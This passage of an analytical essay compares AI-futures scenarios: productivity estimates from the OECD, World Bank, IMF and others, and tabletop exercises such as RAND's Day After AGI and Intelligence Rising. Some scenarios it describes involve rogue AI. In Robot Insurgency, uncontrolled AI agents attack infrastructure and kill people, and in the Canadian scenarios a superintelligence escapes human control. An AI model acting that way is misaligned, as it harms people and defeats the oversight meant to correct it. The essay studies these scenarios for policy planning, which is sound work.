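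Comparing several scenarios helps in judging a proposal such as Plan A. In CFG's Arms Race, the US rejects a pause because it can't verify one, so reliable inspection technology would remove the stated objection. In RAND's Corked Bottle, a treaty exists but both sides cheat because inspection is patchy, and better technology would help there too. In CFG's Plateau, there may be nothing to pause, and the money spent on inspection would be wasted, though Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost only a few billion dollars. Early work on verification therefore looks worthwhile in several futures, including ones where the rest of Plan A never happens.

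In the Wild Frontier, by contrast, AGI is cheap, chips are everywhere, and companies, criminals and small states all build their own systems. Counting chips in large data centres would then achieve almost nothing. Alexander accepts that agreements that don't rely on trust become impossible once modest hardware is enough to train dangerous AI. Plan A tries to delay that point by slowing the discovery of more efficient methods, but a government that adopted it would need a second plan in case this failed.

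The scenarios differ less than their number suggests, because the think tanks share people and ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on CFG's drafts, and CFG used the computing forecasts behind *AI 2027* as an upper bound for its own. Pavel and colleagues cite *AI 2027* as an example of a detailed scenario, and a manager of the RAND centre that produced their report also advised CFG. Of the scenarios described here, only CFG's two gradual ones explore at length what happens if AI becomes useful and disruptive but never reaches human level in every area. A finance or education ministry preparing for that possibility will find more useful material in the British and OECD sets.

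## Economic scenarios with numbers

The British writers expect AI to bring a "boom" in one scenario and a "modest rise" in another, and leave the treasury to estimate the resulting tax revenue. Economic institutions instead start from measurements of how much AI helps individual workers, scale them up to the whole economy, and vary the assumptions to get several scenarios. In most of their results, AI adds between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Economists who assume that AI will eventually do all human work get far larger figures.

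### The task-based calculation

Many of these estimates use a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2024. It divides the economy into tasks and multiplies three numbers:

gain = e × a × s

Here e is the share of tasks exposed to AI (those it could make much faster), a is the share of firms that adopt AI for those tasks, and s is the average cost saving. If 40% of tasks are exposed, 40% of firms adopt AI within ten years, and they save 30% on average, the gain is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 4.8%, or about 0.47% a year.

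This is a gain in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rises by more because firms respond by investing in equipment. If capital earns a third of all income, a common assumption, the gain in labour productivity is 1.5 times as large, here about 0.7 points a year. Estimates are comparable only when they use the same measure. Acemoglu's result, for example, appears in some publications as 0.07 points a year of total factor productivity and in others as 0.1 points of labour productivity.

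The formula multiplies its factors, so halving any one halves the result, and the factor with the widest range of plausible values matters most. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, cite experiments in which AI made workers 14% more productive in customer service and up to 56% in coding. They expect 30% to 60% of American firms to use AI intensively by 2034. In finance and similar services, 50% of tasks are exposed to 2023's language models alone and 80% to those models with extra software, compared with about 10% and 30% in farming and construction. Reasonable round numbers for a whole rich economy are 30% and 50%.

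| Factor varied, others as in the example | Low value | Gain per year | High value | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 30% | 0.35% | 50% | 0.58% |
| Adopting firms | 30% | 0.35% | 60% | 0.70% |
| Saving | 14% | 0.22% | 56% | 0.86% |
| All three | | 0.13% | | 1.57% |

The saving has the largest effect, but the table exaggerates it because an average over many kinds of work would lie well inside the range from 14% to 56%. Moderate disagreements compound, as the last row shows, so two economists who differ by at most a factor of four on any one number can reach results that differ by a factor of twelve.

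### The OECD's scenarios for the G7

Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD applied the method to each sector of the G7 economies. They set the saving at 30%, the average of the three most precisely measured effects. They counted a firm as an adopter only if it uses AI regularly in its core business, so occasionally drafting an email with a chatbot does not qualify. Questions about AI differ between national surveys, and the economists had to estimate current adoption in Britain and Japan from digital infrastructure, skills and the mix of industries.

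In the three scenarios, adoption is assumed to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again when few firms are left to adopt. The speed of the curve is based on how quickly earlier technologies spread.

| Scenario | Adoption spreads like | AI capability | Extra labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | Language models of 2023 | 0.2–0.4 points |
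| Medium | Computers and the internet | The same models with extra software | 0.5–1.0 points |
| Rapid | Mobile phones | The same models with extra software | 0.8–1.3 points |

The ranges reflect differences between countries. The five most exposed sectors, which include finance and professional services, produce about a quarter of American output but only around 15% of output in Japan, Italy and Germany. The US and Britain gain 0.4 to 1.3 points across the three scenarios, while Italy and Japan gain 0.2 to 0.8. For comparison, information technology added about 1 to 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth during the 1990s boom.

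The American gain more than triples from the slow scenario to the rapid one. Adoption doubles, so the rest of the increase must come mostly from better AI. The scenarios change both at once, and none combines much better AI with slow adoption by firms. For that missing case, with 50% exposure and 30% adoption, the simple formula gives about 0.7 points of labour productivity growth. A ministry deciding whether to subsidise adoption would want that figure, because the gap between it and the rapid scenario is roughly the gain from faster adoption.

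Every scenario holds the saving at 30%, although that factor has the widest range. The most capable AI in the scenarios is a 2023 language model with added software. Systems that can finish a week of an engineer's work would surely raise both the saving and the share of exposed tasks, so the upper figure of 1.3 points looks low as a limit on what is possible. It may still be a fair estimate of what will happen by 2034 if firms are slow to reorganise.

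The OECD's newest estimate is lower: in its *Economic Outlook* of 4 December 2026, it estimated that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The OECD starts from current adoption, and the gain depends on wider and more intensive use, since most firms that have AI have not yet reorganised their work around it.

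### A higher level or faster growth

Most American estimates treat AI as a one-time gain spread over about a decade. Once every suitable firm has adopted it, output stays higher but growth returns to its old rate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in a paper described by Fortune (2025), compare AI to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. They expect AI to make a noteworthy difference to the level of productivity but consider a wide range of outcomes plausible. Growth would stay faster only if AI kept producing new ideas.

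In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published four paths for American output per person up to 2050. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, start from the fact that output per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Depression and the arrival of electricity and computers. On their first path, AI is the latest technology to keep that rate going. On the second, it adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. The third is a benign singularity, in which machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. On the fourth, machines wipe out humanity.

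Wynne and Derr put little weight on the last two paths, which are hypothetical and not based on a model. The second path leaves output per person about 3% above the trend, or a few thousand dollars a year by 2050. However, they took their 0.3 points from the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range of 0.3 to 3.0, whose median is 1.5. The median would put output about 16% above the trend after ten years, and the top of the range about 34%. The chart therefore omits everything between a barely visible gain and the end of scarcity, including many of the more interesting possibilities.

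The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) fills part of this gap for the world economy. The World Bank expects total factor productivity to grow by about 0.8% a year in the 2020s and 2030s without AI. The paper's three scenarios run from 2026 to 2039.

| Scenario | Productivity growth per year | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | Midpoint of published estimates, 0.6 points above the baseline |
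| Optimistic | 1.8% | More hopeful estimates, 1 point above the baseline |
| Transformative | 2.7% | The strongest ten years of productivity growth on record |

The labels for the first two scenarios are shorthand. The World Bank adds the productivity gains directly to potential growth, the fastest rate an economy can sustain without causing inflation. Potential growth was 3.6% in the 2000s and is about 2.2% this decade. If it would otherwise stay at that rate, it would rise to roughly 2.8%, 3.2% and 4.1% in the three scenarios, so only the transformative one would lift it above its 2000s level.

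The World Bank calls the scenarios upper bounds, mainly because they assume poor countries will gain as much as rich ones, although low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's data centre capacity in mid-2025. The label fits rich countries less well, because even in the transformative scenario AI only matches the best decade that some economy has already had. The scenarios therefore leave out any future in which AI does what no earlier technology could.

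### If the investment boom ends

Finance ministries also have to plan for next year, when AI will probably matter more as a source of spending than of productivity. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) assumes in its main forecast that the boom in demand for AI will moderate. On that assumption, it forecasts world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027.

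The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* warned that lower expectations of AI profits could cut investment and cause an abrupt fall in financial markets. This could happen even if AI makes firms more productive, it added, because competition might pass the benefit to customers. A government could therefore correctly predict that AI will be useful and still be unprepared for a crash.

*全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (Feng, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports figures from two downside scenarios. In the OECD scenario, energy stays expensive, share prices fall further worldwide and investors demand more compensation for risk. Growth in 2027 is about 0.7 percentage points lower, but the scenario does not separate the effect of AI from that of energy. Bloomberg's analysts modelled something closer to an AI crash, in which American shares fall by 20%, companies' borrowing costs rise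 and investment in data centres pauses. World output is 1.3% lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and American growth almost stops.

The OECD has also estimated the cost of serious AI failures in the US, from faulty AI in commercial software to an AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure. Feng reports estimates of $11 billion to $85 billion per incident. The largest is about a twentieth of the loss in Bloomberg's scenario, but the OECD considers the indirect effects uncertain. For example, cyberattacks on banks can lead customers to withdraw deposits and banks to lend less.

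The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* uses a model of the American economy to simulate the news that productivity will be much higher in a year. In the simulation, the news acts like a rise in demand, so growth and inflation both go up before the productivity gains arrive. A central bank might then have to raise interest rates, even though most people expect AI to make things cheaper.

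### Scenarios with human-level AI

None of the productivity estimates so far allows for AI that can do every job. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, a 2023 article by the economist Anton Korinek for the IMF's magazine, sets out three scenarios that differ on this point. Korinek asked whether the complexity of the tasks a human brain can perform has an upper limit. If it has none, people can keep moving to harder work as machines take over the easier work, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. If there is a limit, AI may reach it, leaving people no harder work to move to.

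| Scenario | Limit to human ability | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | None | Grows as in past decades | Keep rising |
| Baseline: AGI in 20 years | Yes | Grows much faster | Rise, then collapse near AGI |
| Aggressive: AGI in five years | Yes | Grows much faster, sooner | Rise, then collapse within five years |

The curves for output and wages come from a model in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. The same mechanism produces the boom and the collapse. While AI can do only some tasks, the economy still needs people for the rest, so better machines make human work more valuable. Once machines can do everything, firms can add machines instead of workers, and labour no longer earns high wages because it no longer limits output.

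Korinek gave each scenario a probability of more than 10%, though few scenario writers assign probabilities. He also listed reasons why the effects might be milder than in his model, which describes an efficient economy with competitive wages. Regulation, slow organisations or a shortage of chips might delay automation, and society might insist on human judges and priests. His main conclusion about policy does not depend on the scenarios' dates. The automation that lowers wages also sharply raises output, so there would be enough wealth to compensate workers, if governments had built the means to distribute it.

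### Which tasks can be automated at all

Estimates of AI's effect on growth range from almost nothing to an explosion mainly because economists disagree about how much work AI can take over. They disagree much less about how well it does the tasks it can already do. A simple limiting case shows why this matters. Suppose AI does a share f of all work for free, the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, and displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. Output is then multiplied by

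1 / (1 − f)

| Share of work that AI does for free after ten years | Output compared with no AI | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.2 times | 1.8% |
| 50% | 2 times | 7.2% |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% |

The first row uses the share from the earlier example, 40% of tasks in 40% of firms, or 16% of the work. A saving of 30% on those tasks gave a gain of 0.47% a year. Even if AI did them for free, the gain would be only 1.8% a year, because the other 84% of the work would still take as much labour as before. Raising the share from 16% to 90% increases the gain far more than any improvement in the tasks already covered.

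According to the World Bank, studies of the US estimate that 5% to 15% of tasks will become more productive. With a share of 5% and an average saving of 14%, the gain over ten years is 0.7%, or Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year. In Korinek's AGI scenarios, the share can reach 100%. The formula then has no finite answer, and other limits, such as energy and materials, would constrain the gain instead. Acemoglu and Korinek could get these results even if they agreed on what AI does for a programmer today.

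The assumption of fixed proportions is strict. If customers replaced expensive human services with cheap AI ones, output would grow faster. The World Bank also mentions the opposite tendency, called Baumol's growth disease. As automated goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on what machines can't do, such as care, where productivity rises slowly. Those sectors then slow average growth more.

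### The IMF's workshop of December 2025

*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer workshop that Korinek helped the IMF organise, which took AI progress as given. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups, each with one scenario and certain topics, such as taxes or trade. In the first session, they worked out what would happen if governments changed nothing. In the second, they worked out how governments would probably respond or should respond.

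Both scenarios assume that AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and that robots soon handle most physical work. The organisers took these dates from the heads of leading AI companies, although they knew that most economists expected much slower progress. In the baseline scenario, regulation, public hostility and infrastructure shortages slow adoption, and in 2027 investors lose faith in the profits. In the runaway scenario, AI spreads through the economy with little resistance, and some firms have no employees at all.

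"Baseline" is a misleading name for a future with expert-level AI by the early 2030s, because readers could easily take it for the IMF's central expectation. The scenario set is best for questions about speed. A finance ministry can't use it to decide what to do if AI progresses more slowly than its developers predict.

The results are qualitative. Growth rises in both scenarios, and more in the runaway one. As wages shrink, governments collect less income tax just when more people need support, and taxing companies instead makes up only part of the loss because capital can move abroad. Countries that buy AI services from elsewhere suffer most. Social insurance tied to employment stops working well. The net effect on prices is uncertain. Automation lowers them by increasing supply, and unemployed people lower them by buying less, but higher returns lead companies to invest more, which raises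 them.

Barhoumi and colleagues report that real interest rates offer one way to check such scenarios against investors' expectations. If investors expected explosive growth, or extinction, they would have less reason to save, so real rates would rise well in advance. Rates at the time of the workshop gave little sign that investors expected extremely rapid growth soon, though investors can be wrong.

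Figures for jobs need more care than those for growth. Kurtenbach quotes IMF head Kristalina Georgieva as estimating that AI will affect around 40% of jobs worldwide. This includes jobs that AI improves as well as those it eliminates, so it is not a forecast of 40% unemployment. Research that economists presented at the workshop explains why exposure to AI alone is a poor guide to employment and wages. Satellite navigation took over the part of taxi driving that needed the most expertise. More people could then do the job, so employment rose while wages stagnated or fell. Proofreading software took over the easier part of the work, which left fewer but better-paid jobs. To predict such effects, a labour ministry would need to know which part of each job AI takes over.

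### The World Economic Forum's four futures

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) again uses the simplest design, a grid whose two axes are the pace of AI progress and how many workers have the skills to use AI. The Forum, which brings together large companies and governments, developed the scenarios with corporate chief strategy officers and other experts, and wrote them mainly for businesses.

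| | Many workers ready for AI | Few workers ready for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential AI progress** | Supercharged Progress: many occupations vanish, but new ones grow fast and people direct teams of AI agents | The Age of Displacement: firms automate faster than workers can retrain, and unemployment soars |
| **Incremental AI progress** | Co-Pilot Economy: the AI bubble bursts, and people use modest tools to do their jobs better | Stalled Progress: gains go to a few firms and regions, and many displaced workers end up in worse jobs |

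The Forum also reports a 2024 survey of more than 10,000 executives. About 54% expected AI to displace many jobs, and 24% expected it to create many. About 45% expected higher profit margins, but only 12% expected higher wages. The survey shows what executives believed two years ago, when AI was far weaker. It is poor evidence of what will happen and more useful as a sign of what they might try to do.

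For each scenario, the Forum lists eight indicators, including productivity growth (now 1.5% a year) and unemployment (now 5%), and marks with arrows whether they rise or fall by 2030. It describes the arrows as illustrative, and they give no amounts that a treasury could use in calculations. The indicator for AI capability is hardly usable even for showing which scenario is unfolding. It relies on a benchmark on which the five best models already average 84.2%, which leaves little room to distinguish exponential from incremental progress.

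The narratives contain a few numbers, some of which do not fit the scenarios' labels. In Supercharged Progress, investment in AI passes $1.3 trillion between 2025 and 2030. Forecasters expected five American companies alone to invest $736 billion in the first two of those years, so passing $1.3 trillion would require no acceleration. In the same scenario, world growth comes close to 10% a year, roughly three times the present rate. By the limiting formula above, an increase of that size would require AI to do about half of the world's work for free after ten years, but the Forum's scenario allows only five years.

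## Exercises in which people play out a scenario

Economists at the IMF's workshop worked out how governments would probably respond to expert-level AI, whereas people in a tabletop exercise play the government themselves. A facilitator presents a scripted crisis, the players decide what to do, and observers note what the players argue about and ask for.

Exercises are good at exposing powers and information that a government lacks. If the players agree to cut a compromised data centre off from the internet, they have to work out who may give that order, whom to call, and which hospitals depend on the machines. If none of them knows, they have probably found a real gap, which a lawyer or an engineer can check afterwards. Exercises also show how people decide when facts are missing, and which facts would change their minds.

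An exercise cannot show that its crisis is likely, because the designers choose the crisis beforehand and it happens in every run, however improbable it is. Repeating a cyberattack scenario with a hundred groups would not add to the evidence that anyone will launch such an attack.

### A simulated meeting of the president's advisers

RAND's Day After AGI exercises adapt a method that its analysts first used to study nuclear proliferation. In 1995 they applied it to attacks on information systems, in an imagined conflict between Iran and the US over a threat to Saudi Arabia. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs of that exercise in five months, with revisions along the way.

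*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the present design. Ten to sixteen players usually simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their post but need not imitate anyone who has held it. The session takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

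Each session has two turns. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and takes their questions, and the facilitator leads them through aims, options and consequences. In the second turn, the players learn new facts, which usually make things worse. They then review their earlier decisions, and some groups discuss what could have prevented the crisis. Analysts compare the notes from all runs of a scenario, looking for the judgements that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the response plans, or "playbooks", that players thought someone should have written in advance.

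RAND's designers chose crises because they think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US to handle mainly through laws passed in advance. They think American policy will more likely develop in response to particular incidents, so it makes sense to rehearse some.

By autumn 2025, Rich Girven of RAND had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which is about 13 players per run. RAND has since raised the total to the hundreds, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

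### Decisions that depend on missing facts

Smith and colleagues cover four runs of Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten with 119 players. Girven also announced a report on a scenario called Cyber Surprise. RAND's European branch used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of these exercises, in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played members of a cabinet.

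| Scenario | Runs | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the US government for support. |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading worldwide. |
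| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. |
| European exercise | 3 | Criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional state-backed model, for cyberattacks on a large scale. An equally capable open-weight rival with few safeguards then appears. |

In Robot Insurgency, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they saw a need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The US could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also looked for measures that would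 make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications.

The players of Two Moonshots had to judge whether the claims about AGI were true and whether the first country to build it would keep a lasting advantage. Those who believed in such an advantage favoured aggressive measures, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Better intelligence would have settled only part of the disagreement, because the players also differed over which danger mattered more. RAND's written scenarios describe who holds power once AGI exists, whereas these players had to choose a policy before anyone knew who that would be.

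In Viral Uplift, players disagreed about whether AI transforms biological threats or merely makes existing ones worse. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. The exercise's most urgent recommendation was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is fairly safe advice even if the scenario is unlikely, because such systems would also help against a natural outbreak.

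### Powers that governments lack

Players in every run of Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted that the US government could do it. Companies own and operate most of the systems, and some of the robots come from abroad. The players also had no detailed list of the infrastructure most in danger, so they used the sectors that the Department of Homeland Security calls critical. Those sectors are too broad to help someone decide, for example, which pumping station to disconnect first.

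Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, players in all four runs wanted a prepared back channel to China and backups for essential systems. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would also need a separate way to talk to companies and allies. Two groups debated what the government should tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

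European officials had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis, so they lost time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also could not evaluate FlowGPT independently and had to rely on its developer, which had an interest in playing down the danger. The state had publicly funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure. When the open-weight rival arrived, the government lost much of its leverage because it could no longer contain the problem through one company.

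American and European players, working from different scripts, both concluded that governments need people who can judge an AI system without depending on the company that built it. Their agreement gives the finding some weight, though both groups' exercises used RAND's methods and staff. A government can also easily check whether it meets this need by counting the people it employs who could do the job.

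Findings about economic disruption are harder to check. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The conclusion that disruption could outpace every tool the government now has is sound within the games, but their designers had decided how severe the disruption would be. If AI instead adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as many economists estimate, existing tools might be adequate.

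### Canada's workshop on national security

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Participants spent a day considering several futures, rather than two hours on one crisis. The group of about 30 included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They received a background paper beforehand and talked in breakout groups, so the workshop was apparently closer to a seminar than to a game.

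Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* by combining five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control over AI and three possible numbers of leading developers. They chose five of the 30 resulting combinations.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as in 2025, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
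| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI, and mostly controllable | Economic upheaval and a gradual loss of human influence | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War that AI triggers or fights | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate to ensure that it serves humanity |
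| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent its development |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme futures because they thought governments neglect them. They left out AGI as a separate stage, reasoning that people could run many copies of it at high speed and would reach superintelligence almost at once. They consider human control of superintelligence highly unlikely, but they included controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

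They left out uncontrollable AI short of superintelligence, reasoning that weaker systems are easier to control. This omission is unfortunate because operators lose control of a system in the British scenario Open Frontier even though progress has slowed, and an intelligence service would probably want to prepare for such an incident before superintelligence.

The main recommendation is that governments start preparing now for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that having no plan would be irresponsible even if the chance were only 5%. Participants also suggested limits on AI in key military decisions, arms control agreements, and checks to stop a chief executive, political leader or country from using AI to seize power. The most far-reaching proposal is to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until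 a legitimate process finds the global risk tolerable.

The recommendation to prepare for superintelligence comes more from the choice of scenarios than from the discussion, because three of the five scenarios include superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined points from the workshop with background literature, so it is hard to tell how much the participants contributed. They invited participants to comment on a draft but say the final text does not necessarily reflect the participants' views. The proposals are not Canadian government policy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and offer them as a starting point for more detailed planning.

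### A game with rival teams

RAND's players are on the same side, but the game Intelligence Rising has four competing teams, two playing states (typically the US and China) and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team writes up to two policy actions in its own words and decides how to direct its AI research, without knowing what the others are doing. It may keep its choices secret. The facilitator then decides the outcomes of all the actions together and adjusts each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

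A "technology tree" shows which advances make others possible. The top of the tree is radically transformative AI, which would change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes every team loses.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. In these games, companies usually ended up in a race, and they often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Teams stole AI models or algorithmic secrets in many of the games, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. Companies tended to side with their own country, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Chip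 supply disruptions slowed progress but did not stop it.

Cooperation usually happened only when governments imposed it, by partnering with companies or nationalising them. Even then, teams struggled to trust each other and often cheated. Yet good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. The facilitators came to worry more that an AI race could lead to war. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese "win" if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, and they now think it critical to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments.

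These lessons come from the memories of three facilitators. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form about the main events, but only 17 forms exist for the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, compiled each facilitator's forms as a reminder. The group chose three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next decade, which storylines recur, and how the facilitators' own views had changed. Each facilitator wrote answers alone. Saeri then led a session in which they sorted the answers into categories and named them.

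The three facilitators sensibly wrote down their views alone before hearing each other's. But they acknowledge that their answers were not independent, because they had been exchanging lessons for years. For most games, they also had no form to check their memories against, and a game that ends in war is easier to remember than one that ends in a dull agreement.

### Few runs and selected players

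The number of runs matters much more for some findings than for others. One run is enough to discover that nobody knows how to shut down a fleet of delivery robots. To learn what officials would usually decide, RAND needs many runs. If players do the same thing in all n runs, and the groups are a random sample, the lowest share of similar groups that would do it, at 95% confidence, is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

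This gives 47% for four runs, 61% for six and 74% for ten. For instance, all four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China against the rogue AI, but this could happen even if only about half of all such groups would want to.

RAND looked for officials who had worked on AI policy or whose agencies AGI might affect, then added people whom invitees and its own experts recommended, so the groups were not a random sample. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues do not compare the decisions these two groups made.

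Smith and colleagues sought a varied group of participants instead of a representative sample, because people with different experience are more likely to notice different problems. Variety is useful when the aim is to list problems, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how a real Principals Committee would choose between them.

Most players of Intelligence Rising came to it by word of mouth. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The facilitators think this made the play more realistic, and it probably made the technical choices more believable. But people who already worry about an AI race may be quicker to start one in a game.

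The nationality of the players also matters. The facilitators observed that China was generally more consistent and rational than the US in reducing risks in the games. Of the 35 games with a physical location, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the US and none in China, so the observation mainly reflects how people in Western countries imagine the Chinese government. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tried another solution in July 2026. Its article *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which members of Congress played the US government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. Such an agent may imitate past Chinese behaviour better than an American player would, but it has no record to learn from in a new kind of crisis.

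### Rules that shape the outcome

Some findings follow almost directly from the script. Robot Insurgency withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and asked players how to respond to the uncertainty. The players concluded that they needed to know who had attacked. They also preferred mutually exclusive responses for different attackers, a more informative result because it came from their own reasoning about China.

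RAND also tells players to assume that technology and known vulnerabilities have barely changed from the present, apart from what the script specifies. This keeps the discussion on familiar institutions, but it puts the defenders at a disadvantage. AI that can take over factories would probably also have helped companies find and fix weaknesses beforehand. The players asked for AI-enabled defences, and a version that included them might end less hopelessly.

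The rules of Intelligence Rising have an even greater influence on the outcome. Its designers wanted to explore race-like conditions, so the regular appearance of races in the game is weak evidence that real companies and states will race. Teams have cyber power to spend and can act in secret, which encourages espionage. Governments can take only two policy actions a turn, which may help explain why their policies seemed slow. The facilitator also decides whether a nationalisation succeeds and how safe an advanced system turns out to be. The three facilitators, who helped design the game and wrote up its lessons, accept that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. The game's main purpose is to teach players about AI risks, and a dramatic race may work well for that.

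A comparison group would help separate the effects of the rules from the players' own tendencies. RAND could give half its groups, chosen at random, a reliable way to identify the attacker and see whether they reach better or faster decisions. Smith and colleagues plan similar runs in which players have this capability or better protected infrastructure. The comparison would be clear only if nothing else changed. In the first four runs, the team made small changes to the scenario and the options as it gained experience, which improved the discussion but made the runs harder to compare.

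Asking similar people the same questions without a game would also be useful. If an hour's interview produced the same list of missing capabilities, the exercise would have added little except practice. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) partly make this comparison in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, which combines five exercises with interviews and a literature review. They report that all three support a substantial role for business and civil society in managing AI risks. However, the interviews provide limited confirmation because the interviewees worked in business and civil society and might favour such a role.

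### Preparedness and prediction

Girven answers the charge that the crises are speculative by saying that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness". This is a good reply for many findings. A government can agree on a threshold for declaring a crisis without knowing how likely one is, and doing so costs very little. The reply works less well for expensive measures, such as backup systems for a whole country's food, finance and health care. A treasury would have to weigh the danger from rogue AI against floods, pandemics and ordinary cyberattacks, which requires probabilities that the exercises cannot supply.

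Outsiders may also take a rehearsal as a sign that the danger is real. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI companies were preparing for the aftermath of a major AI disaster. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects that news media treat "the scenario itself as evidence of threat", and that serious people's worry then becomes a reason for everyone else to worry. Lawson considers this a failed script that cyber policy has followed for thirty years, and adds that the script assumes the public will panic and that Washington will act only after a catastrophe.

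The criticism applies more to how people use exercises than to the exercises themselves, and RAND's analysts state plainly that AGI remains hypothetical. But a vivid two-hour crisis can leave senior officials with a stronger sense of danger than the evidence supports, and the after-action reports do not measure whether players' beliefs about likelihood changed. RAND could easily check this by asking players for a probability before and after each session. If the estimates rose, the script would be the only plausible cause, because players learn nothing during the game about how likely the scenario is in reality.

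## Expert review before publication

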